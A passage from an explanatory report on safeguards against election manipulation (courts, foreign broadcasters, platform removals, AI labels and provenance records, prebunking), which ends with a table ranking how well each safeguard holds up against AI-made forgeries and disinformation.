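- The decision should not rest on classified information alone, and it should set out the violations and the evidence, as Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025) reports.
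- The people affected must be able to present their own views and evidence, according to G4Media.

The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* makes clear that the commission did not judge the facts of the Romanian case. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, nevertheless treats the report as showing that the annulment broke several democratic standards. The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, says that the commission backed the court's reasons, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), but this seems to be an overstatement. The most solid of those reasons, that Georgescu broke the campaign finance rules, does not depend on any Russian involvement.

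Officials barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, and the centrist Nicușor Dan beat George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR. In November 2026 AUR presented a report of more than 430 pages against the annulment (Antipa, 2026, *Raport AUR despre alegerile anulate*). Dan's office replied that the report contained no new legal arguments (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*). Dan then said that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Two years after the annulment there was still no official report on what happened, according to Digi24 (2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*).

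Malawi's judges handled a similar decision better. In February 2020 they annulled the 2019 presidential election after months of public hearings, at which lawyers showed tally sheets altered with correction fluid. The opposition won the new vote, and the president left office.

### Independent journalism and broadcasts from abroad

Journalists can expose things that counting can't, such as who paid for a crowd or who owns an outlet. By airing one tape, Peru's Channel N started the fall of a government that had bought every larger channel. But this works only if the ruler can't cut journalists off from the public, which is why exile media and foreign stations matter.

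Access to uncensored news may do little on its own. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship. Nearly half didn't use them, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news sites. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, those students kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government. *Opium for the Masses* (2009), by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, found that West German television made East Germans more content with their regime, probably because they watched it for entertainment. Foreign stations seem to work best when people already have a reason to look for news, as Russians did during the coup attempt of August 1991.

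Juntas act as though foreign broadcasters matter. *Shifting Alliances in West Africa* (Terren, Van Aelst and Van Damme, 2025) reports that Mali banned Radio France Internationale and France 24 in March 2022, after online networks had called for a boycott of both. In November 2025, Mali suspended the French channels TF1 and LCI over their coverage of a jihadist fuel blockade. Malick Konaté, a Malian journalist in exile, says in *How West Africa is fighting disinformation* (Fischer, Zaidi and Blanchard, 2024) that reporters can either censor themselves or leave. In Venezuela, internet providers blocked fact-checkers' websites, and some fact-checkers now work from abroad.

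Democratic governments have meanwhile cut funding for international broadcasting and independent media. In March 2025 Donald Trump ordered the agency that runs America's foreign broadcasters to shrink to its legal minimum. Voice of America sent almost all its staff home and went off the air for the first time since 1942. Radio Free Asia stopped producing news at the end of October and restarted only some broadcasts in early 2026. The United States was also a major funder of independent outlets abroad through its aid agency, USAID, until it froze foreign aid in January 2025. ECFR's *The bear and the bot farm* calls African efforts against disinformation creative but "fragmented and underfunded".

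It also recommends supporting African influencers who can challenge Russian narratives. Open funding might help, but covert funding would probably backfire, as France's fake accounts did.

Terren and colleagues suggest that monitoring the news could give early warning of a campaign. They found that mentions of Russia in articles about Mali rose by 1,576 percent between August and September 2021, months before Wagner's fighters arrived. But Reuters reported in September that Mali was close to hiring Wagner, so the increase probably reflected news of the deal rather than predicting it.

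### Platforms, labels and advance warnings

Platforms can see data that outsiders can't, such as which accounts share a device or a payment card. Removing accounts exposes a network and cuts its reach, at least for a while. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) found that misinformation then fell among the removed users' followers too, but could not fully separate this drop from the effect of the election dispute ending. Removal also depends on the company's willingness to act, and it usually comes late. For example, Facebook removed CLS Strategies' network nine months after Morales left Bolivia.

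Labels are meant to tell people when content is AI-generated. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the labels made readers trust both true and false headlines less. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues found that readers believed the labels, but the messages persuaded them as much as unlabeled ones did. Labels also depend on advertisers disclosing their use of AI. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that, of 220 videos for the US midterms made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent did not disclose it.

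Provenance records instead help people confirm that footage is genuine. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The record is useful only if platforms keep it. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying such a record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that it was not real, and only in the description. Most genuine recordings, such as a protester's video from an old phone, have no record, so a missing one doesn't prove that a video is fake. Signing can also fail. Nikon withdrew its certificates in 2025 after a flaw let one of its cameras sign images it had not taken.

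European Union laws add legal pressure for these measures. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok over Romania's election on 17 December 2024, eleven days after the court annulled the vote. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. A third law, on political advertising, unintentionally led Meta and Google to stop accepting political ads in the EU in 2025. Voters therefore no longer had public archives of new ads, while unpaid and covertly paid posts continued.

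Some governments have used laws against false news to silence accurate reporting. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in 2021 in what many scholars call a self-coup. The next year he decreed prison terms of up to five years for spreading false information online. In May 2024 a court sentenced two well-known broadcasters, Borhen Bsaies and Mourad Zeghidi, to a year in prison each. After a seizure of power, the new ruler usually decides what counts as false under such a law.

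Advance warnings teach people about a manipulation before they meet it. Roozenbeek and colleagues, in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at recognising the techniques. Carey and colleagues, in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), found that explaining in advance how officials protect the vote raised confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil.

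Answering propaganda after people have seen it can be much harder. Di Tella and Galiani (2019) showed Argentines a government-sponsored attack on the main challenger in the 2015 presidential run-off. The attack cut support for him by 6.5 percentage points, and none of his campaign's three replies (a positive message, a direct answer and a counter-attack) had any effect.

### How strong the evidence is, and what AI changes

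This ranking puts first the safeguards whose findings an outsider can check and whose effects researchers have measured or several cases confirm.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel vote counts | Strong for exposing false totals, mixed for removing rulers | Weakens it little where sheets carry signatures and codes |
| Independent broadcasters | Strong in some elections, but access alone can do nothing | Weakens it through fake clips and easier denials |
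| Advance warnings | Good experiments, small effects | May strengthen it |
| Account removals | Moderate, mostly from one platform | Weakens it, because replacing accounts is cheap |
| Courts | A few cases, with opposite lessons | Weakens it where judges rely on recordings |
| AI labels and provenance records | Labels change little, and few platforms show the records | Weakens labels most, since free models need not add them |

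Courts rank low because there are few cases, but a good court can do more than any measure ranked above them. Independent opinion polls and rules against recognising coup leaders do not fit the ranking well. Polls can expose invented popularity, but AI respondents can corrupt online ones. Rules against recognition have often lapsed once the coup leader won a vote.

AI may make advance warnings more effective because a chatbot can answer each person's particular doubts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and people who think an election was stolen may not want to discuss it with a chatbot.

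Parallel counts hold up best against AI forgery because their evidence is spread among so many people. A forger could now use AI to make a convincing results sheet in seconds, but to overturn the Venezuelan count they would need thousands of sheets with valid codes and would have to explain why the party agents who signed the originals remembered different numbers.
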